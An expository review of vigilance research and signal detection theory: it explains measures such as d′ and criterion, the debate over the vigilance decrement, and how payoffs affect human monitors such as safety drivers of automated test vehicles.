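# Pay, feedback and accountability as ways to sustain monitoring performance

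## Watching for rare events and how it is scored

Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens and to notice it when it does. Air traffic controllers, factory inspectors, sentries and the staff who watch patients' vital signs all depend on it, and most people get worse at it as the watch goes on. Employers use pay, feedback, supervision and the threat of punishment to get better work out of people, and psychologists have tested most of these methods on people doing monitoring tasks. It is hard to tell whether a method worked, because a person can report more events without getting better at noticing them.

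The safety driver of an automated test vehicle watches for rare events on public roads. The software drives while the safety driver supervises from inside and takes control when needed, which is called a takeover. Vehicles with California testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's motor vehicle agency (California DMV, 2026). Very little of that distance calls for a takeover. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, calculated from the agency's data that Nuro, one of the permit holders, had 244 disengagements (switches from software to human control) in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, that is one in about 26 hours, or just over three eight-hour shifts. At the previous year's rate of one every 2,044 miles, it would be about one in ten shifts.

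A safety driver can fail to take over when the situation requires it, as happened in the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, or can take over when the software is working well. Disengagement counts are a poor guide to either error because they combine necessary and unnecessary takeovers and leave out those the driver should have made but didn't. Each company also decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. So when Nuro's distance between disengagements fell by two thirds in a year, the software may have got worse, the routes may have got harder, or the drivers may have become more willing to take over.

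### Mackworth's clock

Systematic research on the problem began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines, and missed more of them the longer they looked. They were well trained, and the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews, notes that they clearly had every reason to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his first paper on it in 1948.

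Mackworth's Clock Test was a stand-in for the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white clock face in equal steps, one per second, and participants had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

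Detections dropped after the first half-hour and stayed down. Shalev calls the decline drastic, while the National Academies put it at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The half-hour break restored performance fully. Psychologists call this pattern the vigilance decrement, which is a fall in detections or a rise in response time during continuous monitoring. Response time matters a good deal in a car, where a late takeover may be no better than none. According to later work that the National Academies cite, the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes on many tasks, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15.

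Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, report that performance feedback, a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or eliminated it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Urging may have helped, however, in one of the 1948 conditions, in which participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. Shalev describes a sharp improvement when the only message, which encouraged them to try harder, came after an hour, although having to wait for a call made performance worse overall. In another condition, Mackworth told participants in advance that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then be on high alert and expect more signals. This briefing had no effect. The design cannot show whether the telephone message helped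 because of what it said or because it interrupted the task.

### Signal detection theory

These results all concern detections, which can change for more than one reason. Signal detection theory is the standard way to distinguish those reasons. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain the basics for vigilance researchers in *Beyond detection rate*.

The theory calls the rare event a signal and everything else a non-signal. It treats the monitor's impression of how signal-like the scene is at each moment as a single number, the strength of the evidence. Non-signals usually produce weak evidence, but a child standing at the kerb can look very much like a child about to run. Signals usually produce strong evidence, but they may not in poor light. Plotting how often each strength occurs, separately for signals and non-signals, gives two bell-shaped curves that overlap in the middle. Evidence in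 the overlap is ambiguous, so even a careful monitor will make some errors.

The monitor therefore needs a cut-off, and responds whenever the evidence exceeds it. Responding to a signal is a hit, and not responding to one is a miss. Responding to a non-signal is a false alarm, and not responding to one is a correct non-response, often called a "correct rejection" in the literature.

Two proportions carry all the information. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that drew a response. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that drew one. To get from these to the curves, we need the function z, which turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it. Thus z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. If the two curves are normal and equally wide, then:

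d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation. It measures how well the monitor tells signals from non-signals, regardless of how readily the monitor responds. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is zero at the midpoint, positive when the monitor requires more evidence than the midpoint to report a signal, and negative when the monitor requires less.

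Suppose a monitor faces 20 signals and 1,000 non-signals, and responds to 18 of the signals and 50 of the non-signals. Then H = 0.90 and F = 0.05, so d′ = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93, and c = −½(1.282 − 1.645) ≈ 0.18. This monitor discriminates well and is slightly cautious, but its false alarms outnumber its hits by almost three to one because non-signals are so common.

Many older studies report β instead of c. β is a likelihood ratio, the height of the signal curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the non-signal curve there. The monitor responds only when the evidence is at least β times as likely under a signal as under a non-signal. For equally wide normal curves, β = exp(d′ × c), which is about 1.70 in the example. Klein and Feltmate describe β as the ratio of hits to false alarms, but that ratio compares the areas under the curves beyond the cut-off rather than their heights at it,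 and in the example it is 0.90/0.05, or 18.

Now hold d′ at 2.93 and move only the cut-off:

| Cut-off | F | H | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.18 | 0.59 |
| As in the example | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| Stricter | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 12.5 |
| Very strict | 0.001 | 0.43 | 1.63 | 117 |

From the second row to the third, the monitor goes from missing one signal in ten to missing more than one in four. The curves have not moved, so the monitor still tells signals from non-signals as well as before, but now needs more evidence before responding. In return for the lost hits, false alarms fall from 50 to 10. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would wrongly conclude that the monitor's attention had slipped.

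A stricter cut-off lowers hits and false alarms together. When hits rise while false alarms fall, the curves must have moved apart, which means that d′ has increased. People got this wrong when the theory was new. Klein and Feltmate recount that at a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one participant reported that with practice his observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. Donald Broadbent, the British psychologist who had brought the theory to the meeting, explained that practice had instead raised d′.

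### Why a detection rate cannot show what an incentive did

If an employer pays a bonus for every signal detected and the hit rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the hit rate alone cannot show whether discrimination improved. If false alarms stayed at 0.05, d′ rose from 2.93 to 3.29, so discrimination did improve. If false alarms doubled to 0.10, d′ is still 2.93 and only the cut-off has loosened, as in the first row of the table. A looser cut-off may still be worth the bonus, depending on the consequences of each kind of error. Conversely, a penalty for false alarms can lower the hit rate of someone who is watching as well as before.

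Much of the early work on incentives has this problem. In *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, Bergum and Lehr (1963) describe 14 experiments for the US Army with about 600 National Guard trainees. The trainees watched a ring of 20 red lamps light up in turn and pressed a button whenever one failed to light. Some could earn money, some got feedback and some had an officer or a sergeant watching them. Bergum and Lehr plot the results as percentages of correct detections, which can rise because trainees watch the lamps more closely or merely because they become more willing to press the button.

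Counting false alarms is the obvious remedy, but it is harder in practice because most people in vigilance experiments make very few. If there are none, F is zero and z(F) has no finite value, so researchers have to add a small correction to the counts. If there is one false alarm in 1,000 non-signals, a second shifts the estimate of d′ by about 0.2, which is a large change for one button press. Skinner and Giesbrecht point to a worse problem. When false alarms start near zero, they can barely fall further, so a stricter criterion shows up only as a loss of hits, which can look like a loss of sensitivity.

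There is also a third possibility, which neither d′ nor c describes: the monitor was not attending at all. This may be an attentional lapse, an unintended gap in which the display or the road goes unprocessed, or it may be chosen inattention, such as a look at a phone. Take the monitor from the worked example and suppose that he attends for only 80 percent of the time, performing exactly as before while he does and never responding otherwise. Overall H is then 0.72 and F is 0.04. The formulas return a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 0.58, a monitor with duller senses and more caution, when in fact he has neither. Klein and Feltmate make the same point in general terms: a stretch without responses is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a fall in sensitivity. (Which of these actually changes during a long watch is still in dispute, 75 years on, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026),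 in *Advances in vigilance research*, acknowledge.)

Steady responses do not prove that someone is paying attention. Railways have long fitted cabs with pedals or buttons that drivers must press at intervals to show they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites early investigations in which drivers came to operate these devices so automatically that they could do it correctly even when they were less vigilant.

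Mackworth's laboratory pointer moved once a second, so he knew how many non-signals there had been. A road test is not divided into units like this, so an analyst must decide what counts as a situation before counting how many times a safety driver correctly did nothing. Without that count, the false-alarm rate and d′ cannot be calculated. The distinctions still apply to safety drivers, but the exact values do not carry over as easily.

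### Average level and decline over time

The remaining distinction is between raising detection throughout a watch and reducing its decline over time. Suppose unpaid monitors detect 85 percent of signals in the first half-hour and 65 percent in the last (the figures are invented). A bonus that changes these rates to 95 and 75 percent raises the average but leaves the decline just as steep, while one that changes them to 85 and 80 percent removes most of the decline without improving the first half-hour. An experimenter who reports only the mean for the whole session would find an improvement in both cases and could not tell them apart.

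The overall level of detection and its decline over time can vary separately in real data. In one of the Fort Bliss experiments, ten-minute rests between half-hour watches kept detections at an almost constant high level, while trainees who worked straight through showed a marked decline. The National Academies describe some experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and his associates in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that the percentage of detections depended mainly on the level at which people began. A safety driver's steady detection rate is therefore not reassuring if it is low, and a measure that helps only in the second hour does not protect a pedestrian who steps out in the first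 ten minutes.

Evaluating a bonus, a feedback display, a supervisor or a camera means finding out whether it changes the monitor's sensitivity, response criterion or share of time spent attending. It also means finding out whether it changes the average level of performance or the decline over time.

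## What declines during a long watch

A monitor may report fewer signals late in a watch because his sensitivity has fallen, because his criterion has become stricter, or because he is attending for less of the time. Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which of these happens, and the answer affects what an incentive can achieve. A criterion is a policy about when to respond, so a bonus for hits should loosen it and a penalty for false alarms should tighten it. Lost sensitivity may be harder to restore with incentives. If signals and non-signals have come to look more alike to the monitor, a bonus gives him a reason to try harder but no better evidence. Incentives should reduce deliberate inattention, such as a driver using his phone, more than involuntary inattention, such as daydreaming.

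### The 1963 disagreement

Donald Broadbent told the 1961 symposium that he strongly suspected a change in the criterion explained the decline in detections. Two years later he and Margaret Gregory published experiments in which participants watched or listened for signals and rated their confidence, which let the experimenters estimate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (β) separately. They concluded that monitors' criterion became stricter as the watch went on. Klein and Feltmate point out that detections did not decline in the study, so there was no decrement for the stricter criterion to explain.

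In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants watched a smoothly moving clock hand and reported brief pauses. Most conditions produced many false alarms, and d′ fell with time on watch. It also fell in a forced-choice version, in which participants know that a signal has occurred and only have to say where, so their willingness to respond doesn't affect the result.

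Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded about every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Broadbent and Gregory therefore ran another experiment in 1965 with a flash every 3.5 seconds, asking for a yes or no and a confidence rating each time, and still found no fall in d′. They suggested that sensitivity might drop only in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate think this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found the fall in both easy and hard versions (d′ from 3.0 down to 1.0), and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

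Over the next decade most of the evidence favoured Broadbent. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, β rose a little, and d′ did not change. In 1970 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the field with Kristofferson. They found more than ten studies in which d′ did not fall, and much of the contrary evidence came from the smoothly moving clock. Jane Mackworth had compared that clock with Norman Mackworth's original jumping one and found that d′ fell only on the smooth one, so the original test, which started the field, may not reduce sensitivity at all. In 1977 Swets reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory. Monitors consistently became stricter, and where d′ fell significantly, it fell by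 about 20 percent.

A stricter criterion can be a reasonable adjustment to the signal rate. Monitors often begin a session expecting more signals than they will get, so they respond too often. As they learn how rare signals are, they respond less, which reduces both false alarms and hits. The psychologist Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this account. Responses outnumbered signals at first, then fell towards the number of signals. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, note that Craig regarded the pattern as an unfortunate by-product of poor training. If he was right, an employer could reduce the decrement by telling people beforehand how often to expect a signal, without paying them extra.

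### Memory load and event rate

Jane Mackworth had also found that d′ fell when non-signals came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies used observations like this to build a taxonomy of vigilance tasks. They sorted tasks by the sense involved, the number of sources to watch, the event rate (the total number of signals and non-signals per minute) and the kind of comparison the monitor has to make. In a simultaneous task, the display shows everything the monitor needs to make the judgement, for example whether one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive task, the monitor must compare each event with a standard held in memory, for example to judge whether both lights are dimmer than usual.

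In their survey, only the event rate and the kind of comparison mattered. Sensitivity fell in some successive tasks with an event at least every 2.5 seconds, and in no other tasks. Parasuraman tested the rule in 1979 with sounds at 15 or 30 per minute. Some participants listened for a tone inside a burst of noise (a simultaneous task), and others for a slight increase in the loudness of a repeated tone (a successive task). Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, but d′ declined only in the group that listened for loudness at the fast rate.

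Supervising an automated vehicle does not fit neatly into this taxonomy. A safety driver can see the car drifting by looking at the lane markings, but can notice late braking only by remembering how the car normally brakes. Driving also has no event rate in the laboratory sense. The taxonomy still gives some reason to worry about the subtler faults, which a driver can recognise only by comparing them with the car's usual behaviour.

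In 1995 See and colleagues challenged the idea that sensitivity loss was so rare. They collected 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they calculated an effect size, which was sensitivity in the first period minus sensitivity in the last, divided by a measure of the error in the data. A positive number means sensitivity fell. They separated sensory tasks, in which a signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. Their averages were as follows, with the number of conditions in brackets.

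| Comparison | Event rate | Sensory | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Simultaneous | High | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive | Low | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Successive | High | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

Nearly every cell shows a loss, although under the 1977 taxonomy only the bottom row should. The largest average loss is in slow, simultaneous, sensory tasks, which should show none, but several cells contain very few conditions. See and colleagues concluded that monitors really do become less able to discriminate in a wide variety of tasks. Klein and Feltmate give the overall average loss as 0.71, although weighting the cells by their number of conditions gives about 0.64. Both figures are in units of the error term of a statistical test, so they don't mean that d′ fell by that amount.

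### False alarms near zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of this apparent loss came from the shortage of false alarms, which makes a stricter criterion look like lower sensitivity. Modern vigilance tasks are especially prone to this because they tend to be short and easy. Some invented figures show the size of the problem. Take a monitor whose true d′ is 4.0 throughout and whose c rises from 1.0 to 1.5, so that his hit rate falls from 0.84 to 0.69. His true false-alarm rate is about one in 740 at the start and one in 4,300 at the end. In a period with 200 non-signals he will most likely make no false alarms either time. A common correction adds half a false alarm to the count and one event to the total, which makes F about 0.0025 in both periods. The formulas then give:

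| | H | F after correction | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.84 | 0.0025 | 3.81 | 0.90 |
| Late | 0.69 | 0.0025 | 3.31 | 1.15 |

Measured d′ has fallen by half a unit although true d′ has not changed, and measured c has risen only half as much as true c. If many of the studies that See and colleagues collected had this problem, averaging their results would not remove it.

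Many researchers use A′ as an alternative measure of sensitivity because it seems to need fewer assumptions. But in simulations that Klein and Feltmate describe, A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, whatever the true sensitivity. Their laboratory had found a statistically significant drop in A′ during a watch, from about 0.905 to 0.886, but the criterion also became stricter, so they now treat the drop with caution.

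Thomson and his co-authors also ran an experiment in which participants read a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For the other group, some of the non-signals were lures, the names of animals without four legs, which appeared as often as the signals and drew more false alarms. When the experimenters counted every non-signal, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and adopt a stricter criterion for responding. When they compared only signals and lures, the stricter criterion remained but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

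Fraulini and colleagues objected that the task was unsuitable for measuring sensitivity or the criterion, and that a shortage of false alarms distorts estimates of both. The figures above support the point about distortion, since measured c was wrong too. But the objection is only a limited defense of the older findings, because a study with too few false alarms to show that the criterion moved also has too few to show that sensitivity fell. Some of the same researchers later ran the word task in a laboratory with 130 people. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2019) reports that they partly replicated the original results.

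The word task also needs careful interpretation because deciding whether a sparrow has four legs doesn't involve faint or ambiguous evidence, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a guess or a slip. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley raise this problem about judgements of single digits and point out that guesses and slips violate the assumptions behind d′.

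### Monitors who are not attending

Jerison and Pickett proposed in 1963 that the important decision might be whether to look at the display. The standard formulas don't account for times when a monitor isn't looking, which is why the monitor who attended only 80 percent of the time seemed to have become both less sensitive and stricter about reporting signals.

The error grows with the time he is absent:

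| Time absent | H | F | Apparent d′ | Apparent c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.050 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.048 | 2.73 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.045 | 2.57 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.040 | 2.33 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.030 | 1.98 | 0.89 |

If a monitor was fully attentive at the start of a watch but inattentive for a fifth of the time by the end, d′ would fall by 20 percent, about the size of the significant declines that Swets found in 1977. Lapses at that rate would therefore be enough to produce those declines, though the match doesn't prove that they did.

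Forced choice doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who picks the right one of two intervals 90 percent of the time when attending, but lapses and guesses on one trial in five, will be right 82 percent of the time overall. Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result is therefore good evidence against a pure change of criterion, but it doesn't rule out lapses.

The raw rates offer one clue to whether a monitor is lapsing or has adopted a stricter criterion. If the monitor never responds while absent, hits and false alarms shrink in the same proportion, so H is 18 times F in every row of the table. A stricter criterion cuts false alarms proportionally more than hits. In the earlier table of cut-offs, the stricter setting raised the ratio of hits to false alarms from 18 to 73. But real monitors sometimes press the button as a guess, and their sensitivity, criterion and lapse rate may all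 change at once. Gyles and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no task yields only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and these two numbers can't determine four unknowns.

### Psychometric curves

Researchers can get more information by varying how strong the signals are. Fatigued senses or a stricter criterion will cost a monitor mainly the faint signals, whereas a lapse is as likely to cost him an obvious one. A psychometric curve plots the proportion of "yes" responses against the strength of the stimulus, and usually looks like a stretched S. In the model that this work uses, it has the form:

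P(yes) = λg + (1 − λ) × S[(x − k)/σ]

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and S is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A stricter criterion raises the cut-off, k, and shifts the curve to the right. More noise in the monitor's judgement, σ, means lower sensitivity and a shallower climb. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of trials on which the monitor is not attending, for any reason, and g is the chance that he says yes on such a trial. If g is zero and λ is 0.20, the probability of a yes levels off at 0.80, because the monitor misses one in five of even the most obvious signals.

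McCarley and Yamani ran the first vigilance experiment to use psychometric curves, reported in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020) and published in 2021 as *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. For 20 minutes, 99 young adults judged whether the gap between two dots was wider than a set value. The gap varied from trial to trial, so a curve could show how often participants called it wide at each width. Each participant completed too few trials for a reliable curve, so McCarley and Yamani used a statistical model that pools information across people. Between the first four minutes and the last four, participants became stricter about calling a gap wide, lost some sensitivity and lapsed more often.

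Later experiments found weaker evidence that sensitivity declines. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online with 129 people and again compared the first and last four minutes. They found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity. By the usual convention, anecdotal means that the results are less than three times as likely if the change is real as if it isn't, and decisive means more than a hundred times. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran two more online experiments, with 102 and 192 participants. They found no strong evidence about sensitivity in either direction, but participants did become stricter, lapse more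 and guess "yes" less often. In a preregistered replication, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

In the largest of these experiments, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*) showed 356 people pairs of probes in shifting visual noise, 40 times a minute. Participants had to compare the gap between each pair with a remembered standard, so this was a fast successive task, the one kind in which Parasuraman and Davies expected sensitivity (d′) to fall. The results gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Participants again became stricter about reporting a signal, lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often.

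Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators and from sessions far shorter than a working shift, though there is some support from elsewhere. Klein and Feltmate report that Román-Caballero and colleagues applied psychometric curves to a large existing data set that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, and found that lapses accounted for the change instead. In California, a team that included Skinner and Giesbrecht asked people to watch a stream of images and pick out those that stayed on screen slightly longer. In one version, 56 participants responded only to the long images, and d′ fell while the criterion became stricter (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*). In another, participants had to judge every image short or long, so a failure to respond no longer counted as a judgement of "short". d′ did not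 change significantly, and only the criterion shifted (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*). Missing responses became more common but did not cause the shift. The response rule may not be the only reason the results differed, however, because the images in the later experiment also changed about half as fast.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) accept that floor effects and lapses can create a false loss of sensitivity, but think this doesn't justify rejecting real losses in every kind of task. They want researchers to redo the taxonomy with methods that avoid these artefacts. In an editorial, Lupiáñez and colleagues (2026) also say that no single theory accounts for the decrement, and note that researchers are moving from d′ towards psychometric curves. Two of the three editors have a stake in the dispute, since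 Smilek was one of Thomson's co-authors and Lupiáñez was one of Román-Caballero's. On present evidence, a stricter criterion is the most dependable change over a watch, and there is good evidence that lapses become more frequent too. Sensitivity may fall in some tasks, but older studies probably overstated how common this is.

### Reading d′ in an incentive study

Suppose a company introduces a bonus, and its monitors' hit rate rises from 0.72 to 0.855 while their false-alarm rate rises from 0.04 to 0.0475. Measured d′ rises from 2.33 to 2.73 and c falls from 0.58 to 0.31. The monitor in the lapse example would produce the same figures if the bonus only got him to attend for 95 percent of the time instead of 80, so these changes don't establish that the bonus sharpened the monitors' discrimination or made them readier to respond. Better attention alone could still save a life in a car. But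 even with unbroken attention he couldn't exceed a d′ of 2.93, and the signals he found hard to see before the bonus would be just as hard to see after it.

When false alarms are close to zero, it is uncertain whether a change in measured d′ reflects a change in sensitivity. A stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity, and a bonus that only makes people readier to respond can raise measured d′. Swets and Kristofferson recommended in 1970 that vigilance researchers aim for a false-alarm rate above about 2 percent, but many experiments since then have had lower rates. Many also don't report false alarms in a usable form. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, finds that researchers still rely too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple response times.

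A higher d′ with a reasonable number of false alarms is good evidence that an incentive did more than change people's readiness to respond. To find out whether it also made them better at telling signals from non-signals, an experimenter would need to include some signals too obvious for an attentive person to miss. If the incentive mainly reduces misses of those signals, it has improved attention rather than discrimination.

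## How payoffs change the readiness to respond

A monitor's decision has four possible outcomes, each of which can bring a gain or a loss. A hit may earn money, a miss may lead to dismissal, a false alarm may bring a reprimand, and a correct non-response usually brings nothing. Changing any of these payoffs, not just the bonus for hits or penalty for misses that employers usually think of, can change the criterion that pays the monitor best. Experimenters can use signal detection theory to calculate this criterion exactly, then compare what people do under a payoff scheme with what would have earned them the most.

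### The best criterion

If a share p of events are signals, and what the monitor observes is L times as likely under a signal as under a non-signal, then by Bayes's rule the odds that the event was a signal are L × p/(1 − p).

If it was a signal, a monitor who responds gets the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss, so he is better off by the sum of the two. If it was a non-signal, a monitor who does nothing gets the value of a correct non-response and avoids the cost of a false alarm, so he is better off by the sum of those. Responding therefore pays better on average when the odds of a signal, multiplied by the gain from catching one, exceed the gain from leaving a non-signal alone. Solving for L gives the best cut-off:

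β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of correct non-response + cost of false alarm)/(value of hit + cost of miss)]

Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, derive this result for psychologists who pay their participants. (Their printed equation has the likelihood ratio upside down, as their own preceding step shows.)

Only the two sums matter, so a $10 bonus for each hit should have the same effect as a $10 fine for each miss. Multiplying all four payoffs by ten gives a monitor no reason to respond more or less readily, because the tens cancel. Higher stakes may make a monitor more alert, but they justify responding more readily only if they rise proportionally more for signals than for non-signals.

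### When signals are one event in a thousand

In this example, a monitor with a d′ of 2 watches for signals that make up one event in a thousand. To keep the arithmetic simple, only errors carry a payoff, and a false alarm costs $1. If the normal curves are equally wide, the best cut-off is c = ln(β*)/d′, which determines the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Cost of a miss | β* | c | Signals detected | False alarms per 1,000 non-signals | False alarms per hit |
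|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 999 | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| $100 | 9.99 | 1.15 | 44% | 16 | 36 |
| $1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 84% | 159 | 189 |
| $10,000 | 0.0999 | −1.15 | 98% | 560 | 569 |

If misses and false alarms carry the same penalty, the monitor does best by letting more than 99 percent of signals pass. Non-signals are so common that he should respond only to overwhelming evidence, which signals seldom provide. In a million events that include 1,000 signals, someone who never responded would make 1,000 errors, all misses. Someone who watched with perfectly steady attention and used the best criterion would make about 997. A monitor whose pay depends only on how often he is right therefore has almost no financial reason to look at the display.

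When a miss costs $1,000, detection rises to 84 percent, but the monitor also responds to 16 percent of non-signals. A safety driver responding at that rate would take over needlessly in 159 of every 1,000 uneventful situations. If he faced one situation a minute (an invented rate), he would make about 76 needless takeovers in an eight-hour shift, while a takeover would be needed about once every two shifts. Most people would probably consider a pedestrian's death far worse than 1,000 needless takeovers. But if a miss cost $10,000, the driver would take over in more than half of all uneventful situations, and the company would learn little about how its software drives.

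Changing the payoffs can only move a monitor along this trade-off between detections and false alarms, while better discrimination improves the trade-off itself. If a miss costs $100, a monitor with a d′ of 3 instead of 2 would detect 77 percent of signals rather than 44 percent, and his false-alarm rate would fall from 1.6 to 1.2 percent.

The formula also implies that a driver should become less ready to intervene as the software improves. If signals fell from one event in a thousand to one in ten thousand and a miss still cost $1,000, β* would rise tenfold and the best detection rate would drop from 84 to 44 percent. To keep the driver as ready as before, the company would have to make a miss cost him ten times as much, or a false alarm a tenth as much.

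These figures shouldn't be used to set bonuses, because the formula assumes that each outcome always has the same value. In *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, Biegler and Brandtzæg show that when payoffs change within a trial, the best bias can point in the opposite direction. Payoffs on a road change from second to second. A takeover that prevents a collision at 50 metres may be useless at 10, so a driver who waits for better evidence may act too late.

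### Costs and rewards in long watches

The first experiments to vary payoffs during a long watch partly supported the theory. In 1966 Levine had 72 people listen for faint tones, each lasting about a third of a second, in continuous noise. They had to report each tone and identify which of several it was. Levine varied the reward for hits, the penalty for errors, and the number of different tones.

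*The Effects of Values and Costs on the Detection and Identification* suggests that people detected fewer signals when misses and false alarms both cost more. The value of a hit had no effect. Sensitivity (d′) did not vary with costs or time spent listening, so the change was in people's response criterion (β). Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, adds that β rose during the session in both the low-cost and high-cost groups, but ended much higher in the high-cost groups. A second auditory experiment in 1968 gave nearly the same results. Higher costs for both errors reduced detections, and the value of a hit mattered little. β varied with costs and time, but d′ varied with neither.

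People may have missed more signals when a miss cost more because these experiments also raised the cost of false alarms. The formula shows how raising both costs can make the best criterion stricter. Suppose a hit earns 5 points, a correct non-response earns nothing, and each error costs 1. The payoff part of β* is then 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17. If each error costs 10 instead, it becomes 10/(5 + 10), or about 0.67, and the best β is four times as high. The reward for hits lowers the best criterion, but it has less effect when the equal costs of the two errors are large. An employer who punishes every kind of mistake more harshly could get fewer detections for the same reason.

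The theory explains the effect of the value of hits less well. In the formula, an extra dollar for a hit counts as much as an extra dollar charged for a miss, so larger rewards should have made people readier to respond. Participants may have cared more about losing money than winning it, or the rewards may have been too small to interest them.

The two experiments are good evidence that payoffs can move the criterion, but weaker evidence that payoffs cannot improve detection in other ways. Fewer lapses may have raised d′ while having too few false alarms to measure made it appear to fall, leaving it unchanged overall. Reece also warns that values of β in vigilance studies are often unrealistically high, and that only changes in them are worth interpreting.

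### Signal frequency against payoffs

Williges's 1971 paper *The role of payoffs and signal ratios in criterion changes* found much weaker effects of payoffs in a visual experiment. For an hour, 48 people watched a glowing panel for changes in brightness that lasted longer than usual. Williges varied the payoffs and the ratio of signals to non-signals, and each person was tested under only one combination.

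In Williges's study, the signal ratio affected both hits and false alarms, and hits declined over time when signals were rarer. Payoffs affected only false alarms, and only when signals were more common. Williges concluded that signal frequency matters more than payoffs in simple visual monitoring.

According to Reece, Williges attributed the difference from Levine's results to what the participants knew. Williges had told his participants how common signals would be, whereas Levine's had only the payoffs to go by. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including which sense people had to use. A modest effect of payoffs could also easily have gone undetected with 48 people divided among several combinations.

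Other experiments also suggest that signal frequency matters. *Manipulating the Response Criterion in Visual Monitoring* describes another hour-long study with 48 people and a glowing panel. When there was one signal for every nine non-signals throughout, detections declined over time, whether the signals were easy or hard to distinguish. When the ratio rose from one signal per nine non-signals to one per non-signal, people detected more signals than a group with constantly rare signals but fewer than a group with constantly common ones. Reece raised the share of signals during an auditory watch and found that listeners became less strict and their detections declined less. In a visual task, she got the same benefit by adding more and more artificial signals while keeping the share of real ones constant.

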